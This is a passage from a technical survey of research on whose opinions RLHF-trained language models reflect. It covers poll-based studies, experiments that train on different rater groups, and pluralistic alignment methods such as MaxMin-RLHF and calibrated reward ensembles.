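and the overall score is the average across questions. Suppose that 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four answers to a question. A model that always gives the most popular answer has a distance of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1$ and a similarity of 0.67. A model that picks at random has a distance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.83. A low score can therefore mean that a model's answers lean the wrong way or that they vary too little.

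All 60 demographic groups in the study were closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

| Group | Similarity to davinci | Similarity to text-davinci-003 | Change |
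|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model is less similar than the earlier one to every group in the table, but the drop is smallest for liberals and high earners. People often cite this study as showing that human feedback moved models toward liberal and wealthy people, which is true only in this relative sense. Much of the overall drop probably occurred because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which is higher than his rating among Democrats. The two models also came out more than two years apart, and OpenAI had changed other things besides the feedback.

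Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resemble the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and university-educated. They don't conclude that the contractors caused the match, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated for its commercial models. The contractor survey included no one aged 65 or over, and every model represented that age group poorly, even those with no feedback training. A lack of older raters therefore can't be the whole explanation.

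GlobalOpinionQA extended the method to other countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, collected 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, and gave them to one Anthropic model trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI. Their similarity measure is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance,

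$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where $P$ is the model's distribution of answers and $Q$ is a country's. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores the order of the answers, so mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" costs as much as mistaking it for "strongly disagree".

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese, or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

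Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond changed its answers, sometimes to stereotypes. When asked to answer as a Russian, it rated sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, while about 31% of Russians did.

Most of the human feedback for this model came from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. The model's American opinions could come from these raters, but they could also come from the pretraining text, which was mostly in English. Durmus and colleagues report in a footnote that they varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, which counts against the raters as the explanation.

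### From answer letters to written answers

Both studies rely on the probabilities that models assign to answer letters, which can change when the options are reordered or relabeled. The main results of Santurkar's team held when they shuffled the options and changed the prompt format. A more serious concern is that these probabilities may not predict what a chatbot writes in conversation. Developers encourage their models not to take sides on contentious issues, yet some models in OpinionQA chose the option to refuse only 1–2% of the time. Santurkar's team left open whether the same leanings would appear in dialogue.

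*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used written answers instead. It compared the base and post-trained versions of three recent open models on 59 Pew questions about economics. The base versions were trained only on text, while the post-trained versions had also gone through the later stages that produce a chatbot. The researchers had each model answer in its own words as a poll participant, sometimes as a member of a specific group such as Republicans or Protestants. A language model then matched each answer to one of Pew's four options. Separately, the researchers asked each model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option.

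The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's real answers, measured in steps along the scale, so lower is better. Giving every option equal weight would produce a distance of 0.58.

| Model | Role-play, base | Role-play, post-trained | Estimate, base | Estimate, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
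| Olmo 3 32B | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.27 |

Two of the three post-trained models did worse at role-play than equal weights would have. Their answers were far too similar. Measured by shared word pairs, they resembled one another 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' answers did. Post-trained models also exaggerated differences between groups to roughly twice their true size, while base models shrank them to about 70%. Yet post-trained models were usually better at estimating the percentages. Post-training therefore seems to narrow what a model writes without removing its information about how opinions vary.

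This study tested how well models role-play other people, not which opinions they give by default, so it supports the earlier finding about concentrated answers more than the one about political leaning. It also can't show which part of post-training is responsible, which Grief-Albert and colleagues list as an open question. Nobody outside the companies can run the role-play comparison on the largest models, because their base versions are unreleased. The closest recent evidence on default behavior is the secular, self-expressive leaning that the Community Alignment researchers found in models' written answers.

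### Before and after each training stage

An opinion poll of a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences. To separate the effects of these stages, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, including intermediate versions where developers had released them.

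The opinion comparison used the 245 questions in GlobalOpinionQA that people in all seven of the study's countries had answered. Before any chatbot training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. Afterward, they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion than to Nigerian opinion. They had also started out closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and those gaps grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. Similarity to German and Australian opinion did not change significantly relative to American opinion. The other chat models showed similar trends.

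The developers of three of the four chat models used preferences from GPT-4 instead of human raters, so a shift toward American opinion doesn't require a pool of American raters at the preference stage. Human raters may still have influenced these models indirectly, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback. The fourth model, Llama 2, did learn from human preferences, but Meta hadn't released the intermediate version, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the preferences from that of the example answers.

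A test on English dialects shows how much the example answers can matter. The models read transcripts of a guessing game played by Americans, Indians or Nigerians, and had to name the secret word. The base versions were right only 5–8% of the time on all three dialects. In one Mistral model, fine-tuning on example answers raised accuracy by 36 points for American players, 28 for Nigerians and 20 for Indians. The later preference stage changed accuracy much less, so checking only for biased raters would have missed the source of the gap.

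Ryan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot trained with a reward model picks up that model's preferences. They used the reward model for a chatbot called Starling to score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll of how favorably Americans viewed other countries (a correlation of 1 would mean identical order). But Starling itself ranked countries much like the other models built on Mistral, including the base model, and its ranking had little resemblance to the reward model's.

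Ryan's team suggests that questions like these rarely appeared in the preference training, so the reward model had little effect on how the policy answered them. If so, the choice of prompts matters as well as the choice of raters. A bias in the reward model may have no effect on the policy's answers about one topic and a large effect on another, depending on the prompts used in training, and an audit of the reward model alone would miss this difference.

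### Training the same model on different raters

The most direct evidence comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, of whom 563 were in the United States, 525 were in Germany and the rest did not state a country. Each person read five prompts with responses and rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which produced 27,375 ratings in total.

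All the prompts concerned gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their scores differed about 85% of the time.

Several groups rated the same material differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If half of women rated a response above some level of toxicity, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. For emotional awareness, the odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants. Americans' and Germans' ratings did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

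The regressions tested 70 possible differences, and seven passed the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce three or four, but six of the seven also passed a 1% threshold, where chance would produce fewer than one. The seventh, between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness, just missed the 1% threshold.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. Both groups in each comparison had the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each one as emotionally aware or not.

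| Training data from | Compared with data from | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Different raters therefore produced measurably different models. For example, GPT-4o-mini marked about 5 percentage points more responses as emotionally aware when trained on ratings from liberals. These effects are modest compared with the earlier reweighting example, where changing the make-up of the rater pool reversed a label. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal, with agreement on toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

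GPT-4o-mini judged every model by one definition of emotional awareness, so the results don't show that White or liberal raters make a model more emotionally aware. Black raters might have found the model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware than the one trained on White participants' ratings, but nobody asked them to compare the two. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on 50 responses, which is evidence that its judgments match those experts', but not that they match each group's.

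A group's higher average ratings don't explain the difference either. DPO learns from which response scored higher, so adding a point to every rating would leave the training data unchanged. The groups must have differed in how they ranked the responses or in how often they gave two responses the same score.

**Technical choices.** In the remaining experiments, Ali and colleagues kept the full pool of raters and changed how they processed the ratings. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models, so more negative numbers mean larger reductions.

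| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

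Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote did, and the five-point scale reduced it 22% more than the two-point scale. In absolute terms, the choice between all ratings and a majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between female and male raters. The choice of scale changed it by 0.044, only slightly more than that difference.

In the researchers' own figures, averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though averaging erases disagreement as completely as a majority vote does. This suggests that the first result has a different explanation from the one they give, which is that their method preserved disagreement.

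Majority vote may have done badly because it suits this scale poorly. If three people rate a response 1, 4 and 5, an average uses all three ratings, but majority vote produces a tie. The researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why majority vote did little better than picking one rater at random.

The methods also used different amounts of data. Only about 15% of responses had unanimous ratings, so requiring unanimity left around 260 responses, compared with 5,475 individual ratings when the researchers kept everything. Converting ratings to the two-point scale removed all the neutral ones. Because the researchers converted five-point ratings instead of asking people again, the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

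The training algorithm also had a larger effect than the choice of raters. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when toxicity was the only goal, so adding emotional awareness made the reduction smaller.

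The choice of raters still matters. Nearly everyone wants a model to be less toxic, so a better method can reduce toxicity further whoever the raters are. On a question such as abortion, a better method would fit the model more closely to its raters' views, and different raters could push it the opposite way. The experiment used gender-related prompts in two wealthy Western countries, and few of its raters were conservative or over 60.

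### Majority votes in hate-speech detection

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a less encouraging result about keeping disagreement. The paper uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labeled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on about half of the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, every rater chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they agreed that the post was bad but differed over how bad.

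Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these disagreements. Raters also highlighted the words that led to their decision, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, both raters highlighted mostly the same words. The study had only three raters per post and no information about who they were, so it can't show whether their thresholds reflect culture or individual habit.

The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots. The first learned only the majority label. The second learned the proportion of raters who chose each label, such as two thirds "hate speech" and one third "offensive". The third learned to predict the labels of 106 individual raters and averaged the predictions.

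| Classifier learned from | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hate/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Individual raters | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the damage, and that projects should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. But accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so a classifier that predicted a minority rater's view would count as wrong. On a post where three raters split two to one, even one of those raters, picked at random, would match the majority only two thirds of the time.

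Training on proportions couldn't be expected to raise accuracy against the majority label, because the label with the largest proportion is the majority label. It can improve the classifier's confidence estimates, and confidence in wrong answers did fall. A moderation system might act on a disputed label if it is 71% confident, but send the post to a person if it is only 50% confident.

This result doesn't contradict the finding of Ali's team, since one study measured agreement with a majority and the other measured the toxicity of generated text. Neither measured how well the trained system served raters in the minority.

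### How optimization narrows the output

Even if a reward model captures a split among raters exactly, the policy may not reproduce it. Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$. The Bradley-Terry model then gives a score gap of $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this gap into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

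The table shows how often the policy gives the response that 60% of raters prefer, for three starting models and three strengths of the drift penalty $\tau$.

| $\tau$ | Starting model gives it 50% of the time | Starting model gives it 80% of the time | Starting model gives it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

The policy is guaranteed to match the raters' split, whatever it is, only when $\tau$ is exactly 1 and the starting model favors neither response. Other combinations can match a particular split by coincidence. For example, a starting model that gives the majority's response 20% of the time reaches 60% when $\tau$ is about 0.23. A very weak penalty makes the minority's response, which scores lower, nearly disappear. A strong penalty preserves the starting model's preference, which could be for the minority's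 response or the majority's. Xiao and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Ali's team cites, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training disregards the minority's preferences almost entirely.

The evidence from real models is consistent with this mechanism but does not prove it. Santurkar's team found that text-davinci-003 had converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports evidence that standard training might reduce distributional pluralism, which is how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches the distribution of views in a population. But fine-tuning on example answers could also narrow the output, particularly if the examples share one style. A clean test would train one starting model on the same comparisons with different values of $\tau$ and measure how often minority responses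 still appear.

Narrow output can satisfy more users than varied output. If each user wants one of two responses and 60% want the first, a policy that always gives the first satisfies 60% of users, while a policy that copies the 60–40 split satisfies only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. Copying the split makes sense when a model represents a population, as in a simulated poll, or when a single answer repeated to millions of people could crowd out other views. Users who only want a suitable answer gain more from a model that responds to what they have asked for.

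### Simulated raters

Recruiting enough people to compare many groups is expensive, so some researchers use language models as raters. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün created 5,000 artificial "villagers" with ages, incomes, education levels and personalities drawn from US statistics. Each villager chose between responses to ten everyday problems, which gave 50,000 comparisons. The researchers trained Llama 3 on all the comparisons with DPO, then used Llama 3 to estimate how much closer training had brought the responses to each villager's choices.

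They report that training helped more with money and work than with relationships, by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that more educated villagers benefited more. The education effect is only 0.0008 for each unit on the study's education scale. With tens of thousands of comparisons, even a difference this small is statistically significant, but no user would notice it.

The larger problem is that Llama 3 played the villagers, learned from them and graded the result. The researchers varied the information they gave the judge about each villager and found the same pattern for education, so a quirk in the judge's instructions is less likely to explain it. This result doesn't show that real people with little education would make the choices Llama 3 made when playing them.

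In the poll experiments by Grief-Albert's team, post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups and gave answers that were too similar to one another. If Llama 3 does the same, simulated raters would make groups look more distinct and more united than they are. Better prompts may not solve this. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompt changes that bring simulated answers closer to individual people's answers can worsen the match to the population as a whole.

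Simulated raters are more useful for testing a training method than for learning what people want. A researcher can give 10% of them a known preference, train a model on everyone's comparisons and check whether the trained model reflects that preference. The result would hold for raters who behave as the simulation assumes, but testing that assumption requires ratings from real people.

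## Training methods that keep several sets of values

A single reward model merges its raters' judgments into one ranking, and optimization then narrows the policy's output further. Researchers have proposed several training methods that keep more of the raters' disagreement. Their general goal, called pluralistic alignment, is to train or design AI systems to reflect several sets of values instead of one average. The term covers aims that require quite different behavior from these systems.

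### Three aims, one question

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Its name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerable model faithfully adopts a chosen value or viewpoint. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a specified population would.

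Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralism with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" Suppose 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot describes all three positions to everyone who asks. A steerable chatbot, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, works out which policy that priority supports and argues for it. A distributionally pluralistic chatbot, asked separately by 1,000 people, recommends broad expansion to about 500, expansion with exemptions to about 300, and no change to about 200.

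A model can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. The distributionally pluralistic chatbot shows each resident only one position, while the Overton-pluralistic chatbot shows them all but may imply that they have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models are bad at this. The aims also suit different uses. A researcher simulating a poll needs the right proportions, but a company's customer support answers should not vary at random.

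Each aim needs its own test. For the Overton aim, Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring what share of people's real positions a reply covers, and what share of the positions in the reply are real. If the chatbot lists broad expansion, exemptions and a total ban on private cars, and no resident wants the ban, it scores two thirds on both measures. Without the second measure, a model could score well by listing every position it can invent. To test steering, researchers need evidence from people who hold the viewpoint, because a model can also change its answer by switching to a stereotype of that viewpoint.

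A test of the distributional aim can mislead if it uses only overall percentages. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size support a proposal, and a model swaps the two figures. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional reward models, such as the one Siththaranjan and colleagues tested on jailbreaks, predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. Some predict a bell curve, described by an average and a spread. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that this shape is often wrong. In HelpSteer2, 24% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. If half the raters give a response 0 and the other half give it 4, a bell curve centers on 2, even though no rater gave that score.

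An alternative method uses diffusion, a technique best known from AI image generators. A language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. Guided by those numbers, a small network then turns random noise into a set of scores by removing the noise in ten steps. Running this 32 times gives 32 sets of scores, which can form several clusters.

Wang and colleagues compared these samples with the ratings that several people gave each HelpSteer2 response. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.80, against 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall mix of ratings for every response. The new model also did best on two other measures of distance. For correctness, it had the lowest Wasserstein distance, but the baseline did better on the other two measures.

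The clusters are a weak sign of real disagreement. The model predicted separate clusters for 56% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by two points or more, but also for 38% of responses on which raters nearly agreed. Raters differed by at least two points on 43% of all responses, so a prediction of separate clusters raises the probability of such a difference only to 53%. Some of the predicted spread may reflect the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar text. Predicting a full distribution may add little if a developer only wants to find disputed items. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models that predicted the whole distribution detected disagreement about as well as models that predicted only its variance.

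A developer still has to turn the spread into a decision. Wang and colleagues usually average the samples, which produces a single number again. They also tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{score} = \mu - \lambda\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the samples, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose everyone gives response A 3 points, while 80% of raters give response B 4 points and 20% give it 0. B has the higher average, 3.2, and a standard deviation of 1.6. With no penalty B wins. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the value Wang and colleagues used, B scores 2.56 and A wins. Choosing $\lambda$ means choosing an aggregation rule, and no amount of rating data can determine the right value.

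The penalty improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in tests of picking the best of several responses. The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the most uncertain predictions, accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. A developer could have people judge the uncertain cases.

Another approach keeps a single policy but lets the strength of preferences vary. DPO multiplies the gap between the policy's two log-ratios by a constant $\tau$, and so treats every comparison as equally decisive. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace the constant with a distribution $p(\tau)$, which training learns along with the policy. The loss for each comparison becomes

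$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[\sigma(\tau\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of the response the rater chose minus that of the other response. Suppose the policy favors one response by a gap of 4. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, the predicted chance that a rater agrees is 98%, and a rater who disagrees adds a loss of 4.0. If $\tau$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, the average is still 1, but the prediction falls to 84% and the loss to 1.9. Isolated contrary choices therefore have less effect on training.

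Imai and colleagues found that ordinary DPO tended to fit the choices of small education groups less well, which the overall average concealed. On PRISM, MixDPO improved the average across groups while keeping the average across comparisons about the same. However, it learns one distribution of preference strengths for the whole dataset, and the choices it learns from don't record strength, so it can't identify which people feel strongly. It also still trains one policy for all users, even if 60% want one answer and 40% want the opposite.

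### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and look for the policy that does best for the worst-off group:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

One method trains a separate reward model for each group of raters, and the developer chooses the number of groups. If the raters' groups are unknown, an algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, refits each model to its members' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This requires a record of which choices came from the same person. During policy training, the method repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the policy's responses the lowest average score, then updates the policy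 to increase that group's reward.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated raters from pairs of groups with opposed preferences. The algorithm assigned every rater to the correct group by the fourth round. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging on behalf of each group, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

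| Training | Pair 1, groups A and B | Pair 2, groups A and B | Pair 3, groups A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| Single reward model, ten A to one B | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

For group B, MaxMin-RLHF is more fairly compared with the middle row, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning its reward models from equal numbers of raters in each group. Its gains over that row range from 0.8 to 8 points, and with only 50 test prompts, the smaller ones could easily be chance. MaxMin-RLHF looks far better against the single model in the bottom row, but that comparison is less fair.

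A small group also supplies few ratings, so its reward model is less accurate. Statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a group supplied 100 of the 10,000 comparisons in a dataset, the error in its reward model will be roughly ten times as large as if it had supplied them all.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, address this by letting groups learn from one another's ratings. They write each group's reward as

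$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} B\, w_u.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features from a language model, and $B$ combines them into a small number of traits, such as correctness or brevity. The whole rater pool helps determine $B$, and only the weights $w_u$, which represent how much the group cares about each trait, are specific to the group.

They tested this on two simulated tasks. In the first, most raters wanted short movie reviews, while a minority mainly wanted positive ones but also valued brevity. In the second, all raters gave some weight to correct answers to math problems, but most wanted short solutions and a minority wanted detailed reasoning. The table shows the minority's average satisfaction with the trained policy.

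| Minority's share of ratings | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When training used each group's true preferences, the minority scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. SharedRep-RLHF came closer to these figures than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority was small, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on math once the minority supplied 15% or more of the ratings. The minority may then have had enough data of its own that restricting it to shared traits did more harm than good. In both tasks, Mukherjee and colleagues gave the groups a trait in common, which suits SharedRep-RLHF. If a minority cares about something nobody else does, other people's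 ratings contain little information about it.

Both methods must compare scores between groups. But only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores have meaning, so shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount can change which group appears worst off. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar point about combining individuals' utilities, which may not be on the same scale.

Even with a common scale, the rule is open to dispute. Suppose that response A is worth 10 to 90% of users and 2 to the remaining 10%, while response B is worth 4 and 3 to the same groups. MaxMin-RLHF chooses B, so 90% of users lose six points each and the rest gain one. An egalitarian may accept that loss, but the rule would allow much larger ones, and it protects a group with cruel preferences as much as any other. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. *MPO* (2025) objects on practical grounds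 that competing objectives make training unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of computation.

The result also depends on how raters are grouped. MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm puts each rater in exactly one group, even someone who agrees with one group about religion and another about tone. If three raters in a group of 50 hold a view that the rest reject, the group's reward model will mostly reflect the views of the other 47, so the method can protect the group without protecting those three. Adding groups may separate them, but leaves fewer ratings for each group. Groups based on nationality or age are easier to explain, but people of the same nationality or age still disagree a great deal. Wu and Bodhwani add that a cluster can predict choices well without matching any real community.

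### Matching the split without groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid groups altogether. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the models that score one of them higher have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. When people split 70 to 30, models with 70% of the weight should favor the majority's choice. The ensemble's error is

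$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big],$$

where $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer the first response, $\hat p$ is the weight of the models that favor it, and the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three responses A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. The single Bradley-Terry model got the split wrong on all three pairs. Two reward models, one for each ranking, reproduce all three splits when weighted 0.6 and 0.4.

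The ensemble doesn't have to grow with the number of raters, just as a modest poll can describe a large country. An ensemble that gives equal weight to the rankings of $k$ randomly drawn people has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$ on a pair where a share $p$ of the population prefers the first response. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so some ensemble of 25 models has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured.

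They therefore use an approximate procedure. They train the first reward model to match the share of votes each response received, then train each further model on the remaining error, readjusting all the weights each time. They tested this with Llama 3 on four datasets with several judgments per pair, although in one of these the "raters" were scoring models. A single ranking must favor one response completely in every pair, so its squared error on a 70–30 split is at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower average error than any single ranking could achieve, and the gains leveled off at about six models.

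This requirement is less demanding than it sounds. A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split through the gap between its scores, but the test excludes such predictions because it counts only which response scores higher. The ensemble's advantage should appear after optimization, when a policy trained on one reward model may stop giving the minority's answer. Halpern and colleagues didn't train the policies, but they used each reward model to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed.

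A calibrated ensemble could serve any of the three aims, because a chatbot could show answers from all the policies, let the user choose one, or pick one at random according to the weights.

An ensemble can still leave out the views of small minorities. If it omits a view held by 2% of people, the squared error on a pair where they disagree with everyone else is only 0.0004, less than a two-hundredth of the error from ignoring a 30% minority. Adding a model for the 2% would therefore reduce the training error very little.

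The ensemble can also match how people split on every pair of responses and still misjudge which responses they like best. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, C, B and the other half ranks them B, C, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50. An ensemble of two models that rank them A, B, C and C, B, A produces the same splits, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if a chatbot gives each model's favorite half the time, half its answers will be C, which nobody ranks first, and none will be B, which half the population ranks first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons of two responses can't rule this out, and that developers would need to ask people to rank longer lists.

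Some models in an ensemble might also reflect views that nearly everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but their guarantee covers only models that disagree with people more than twice as often as the best single model does. In MultiPref, an average of 37% of raters disagreed with the majority, so a model would have to disagree with people at least 74% of the time to be covered. The guarantee is therefore of little use on the contested questions where extreme views matter most.

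### Learning one user's preferences

Personalization adapts the model to each user instead of to a population. It usually relies on patterns learned from other people, because few users will rate enough responses to train a reward model on their ratings alone. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, describes methods that represent each person as a point in a shared space. These methods can cover thousands of people with only a few labels from each.

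A few choices can be enough to infer which reward model suits a new user. Suppose a developer has one reward model for people who want blunt criticism of their writing and another for people who want gentle criticism. Forty percent of users want blunt criticism, and everyone picks the response that suits them 80% of the time. When a new user picks a blunt response, the probability that they want blunt criticism rises from 40% to 73%. After three blunt choices in a row, it is 98%.

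The same calculation works much less well for users with unusual preferences. If only 1% of people wanted bluntness, three blunt choices would raise the probability to just 39%, and the chatbot would stay gentle. If nobody in the rater pool had wanted bluntness, there would be no reward model for bluntness, and the chatbot would stay gentle however many blunt choices the user made.

The number of ratings each person must give depends on how many kinds of people the developer wants to tell apart. Ten comparisons have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds, and fewer in practice because real ratings contain many mistakes. In the PluriHarms study, even 100 of a person's own harm scores only modestly improved predictions of their other scores. Learning someone's moral views probably takes far more feedback than learning whether they like bulleted lists.

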